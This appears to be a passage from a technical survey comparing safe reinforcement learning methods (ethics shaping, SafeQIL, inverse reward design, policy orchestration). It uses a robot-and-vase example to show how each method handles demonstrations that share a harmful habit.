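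At moderate values above the tipping point, the orchestrator used the constrained policy whenever a ghost was edible and the reward-seeking policy the rest of the time. The designers had made it easier to learn when the constraint mattered by giving the orchestrator only one feature of the game, the distance to the nearest edible ghost. At the fork, the equivalent would be to tell the robot how far it is from the nearest vase.

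*Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018), a longer version from the year before, explains that the team could have added the two rewards together and trained a single policy. The team kept two policies so that an observer can see which one is acting, and it criticises ethics shaping for lacking this transparency. This helps someone investigating a broken vase, but the team did not test whether two policies behave better than one.

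### When everyone shares a bad habit

Suppose every demonstrator is in a hurry, goes left and breaks the vase. The table compares what each method would do.

| Method | What it assumes | What designers supply | Result if everyone goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics shaping | Most people act ethically, whatever their goal | Recordings of general behaviour, two thresholds and two scales | Adds a bonus for going left and a penalty for going right |
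| SafeQIL | Demonstrated states are safe and other states may not be | Safe recordings of the task and a measure of similarity between states | Counts the left corridor's reward in full and penalises the right |
| Inverse reward design | The written reward works well where designers tested it | The training environment and a range of possible rewards | No effect, since it uses no demonstrations |
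| Policy orchestration | The demonstrations reveal the constraint | Constrained demonstrations, features of the state and λ | Trains two policies that both go left |

The robot would break the vase under the specified reward anyway, so the habit does extra harm only after the designers correct the reward by subtracting 5 points for a broken vase. The right corridor then returns 5 and the left returns 2, but the habit can keep the robot out of the right corridor, as pessimistic learning can.

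Ethics shaping would still send the robot left if c were above 0.93, because the bonus and penalty would outweigh the 3-point difference. SafeQIL would also send it left, because it would rate the left corridor at 2 and the unfamiliar right corridor at about −12. With policy orchestration, the reward-seeking policy would switch to the right while the other policy might keep going left, and the robot's choice would depend on λ. Inverse reward design would send the robot right, since the corrected reward is evidence that the designers care about vases.

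Constraint inference run on the original reward would also recover, because the demonstrators took the highest-scoring route and it would have inferred no prohibition from that. Ethics shaping and SafeQIL do not check whether the demonstrators gave up any reward, so they can protect customs that don't reduce the reward but can also preserve habits that nobody would defend.

New recordings could eventually replace the habit. Wu and Lin suggest counting only recent behaviour in each state, so that the human policy changes as people do. Once most of the recent recordings showed people taking the right corridor, the bonus would move there. With SafeQIL, designers would have to remove the old recordings, because otherwise the left corridor would remain among the states it treats as safe.
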